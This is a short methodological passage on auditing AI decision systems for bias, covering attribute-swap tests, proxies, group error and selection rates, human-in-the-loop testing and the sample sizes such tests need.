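Before claiming that a bias is gone, a developer should change the protected attribute in otherwise identical inputs and count how often the decision changes. These tests should use the real system's prompts, documents and selection rules, since adding a company description brought back a bias that had seemed absent. The tests should also vary proxies for the attribute, such as colleges, languages and activities. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic search for attributes that nobody has thought of. It proposes possible influences on a model's decisions and tests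 each one by altering the input.

Swapping attributes does not show whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. To measure that, the developer needs correct answers that are not themselves biased. The developer should report each group's true and false positive rates as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can shrink just because results got worse for the better-off group. The developer should also report selection rates, because disparate-impact claims often start from them. If other people will train their own readouts, the developer should refit one on ordinary data and repeat all the measurements.

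When a person makes the final decision, the test should include that person. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 participants screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. Participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when its bias was moderate.

The tests also need enough people. If a model accepts about half of each group, comparing 100 people from one group with 100 from another gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 19,000 people in each group. Tests that change the name on the same CV can use fewer people, because most decisions will be the same for both versions.
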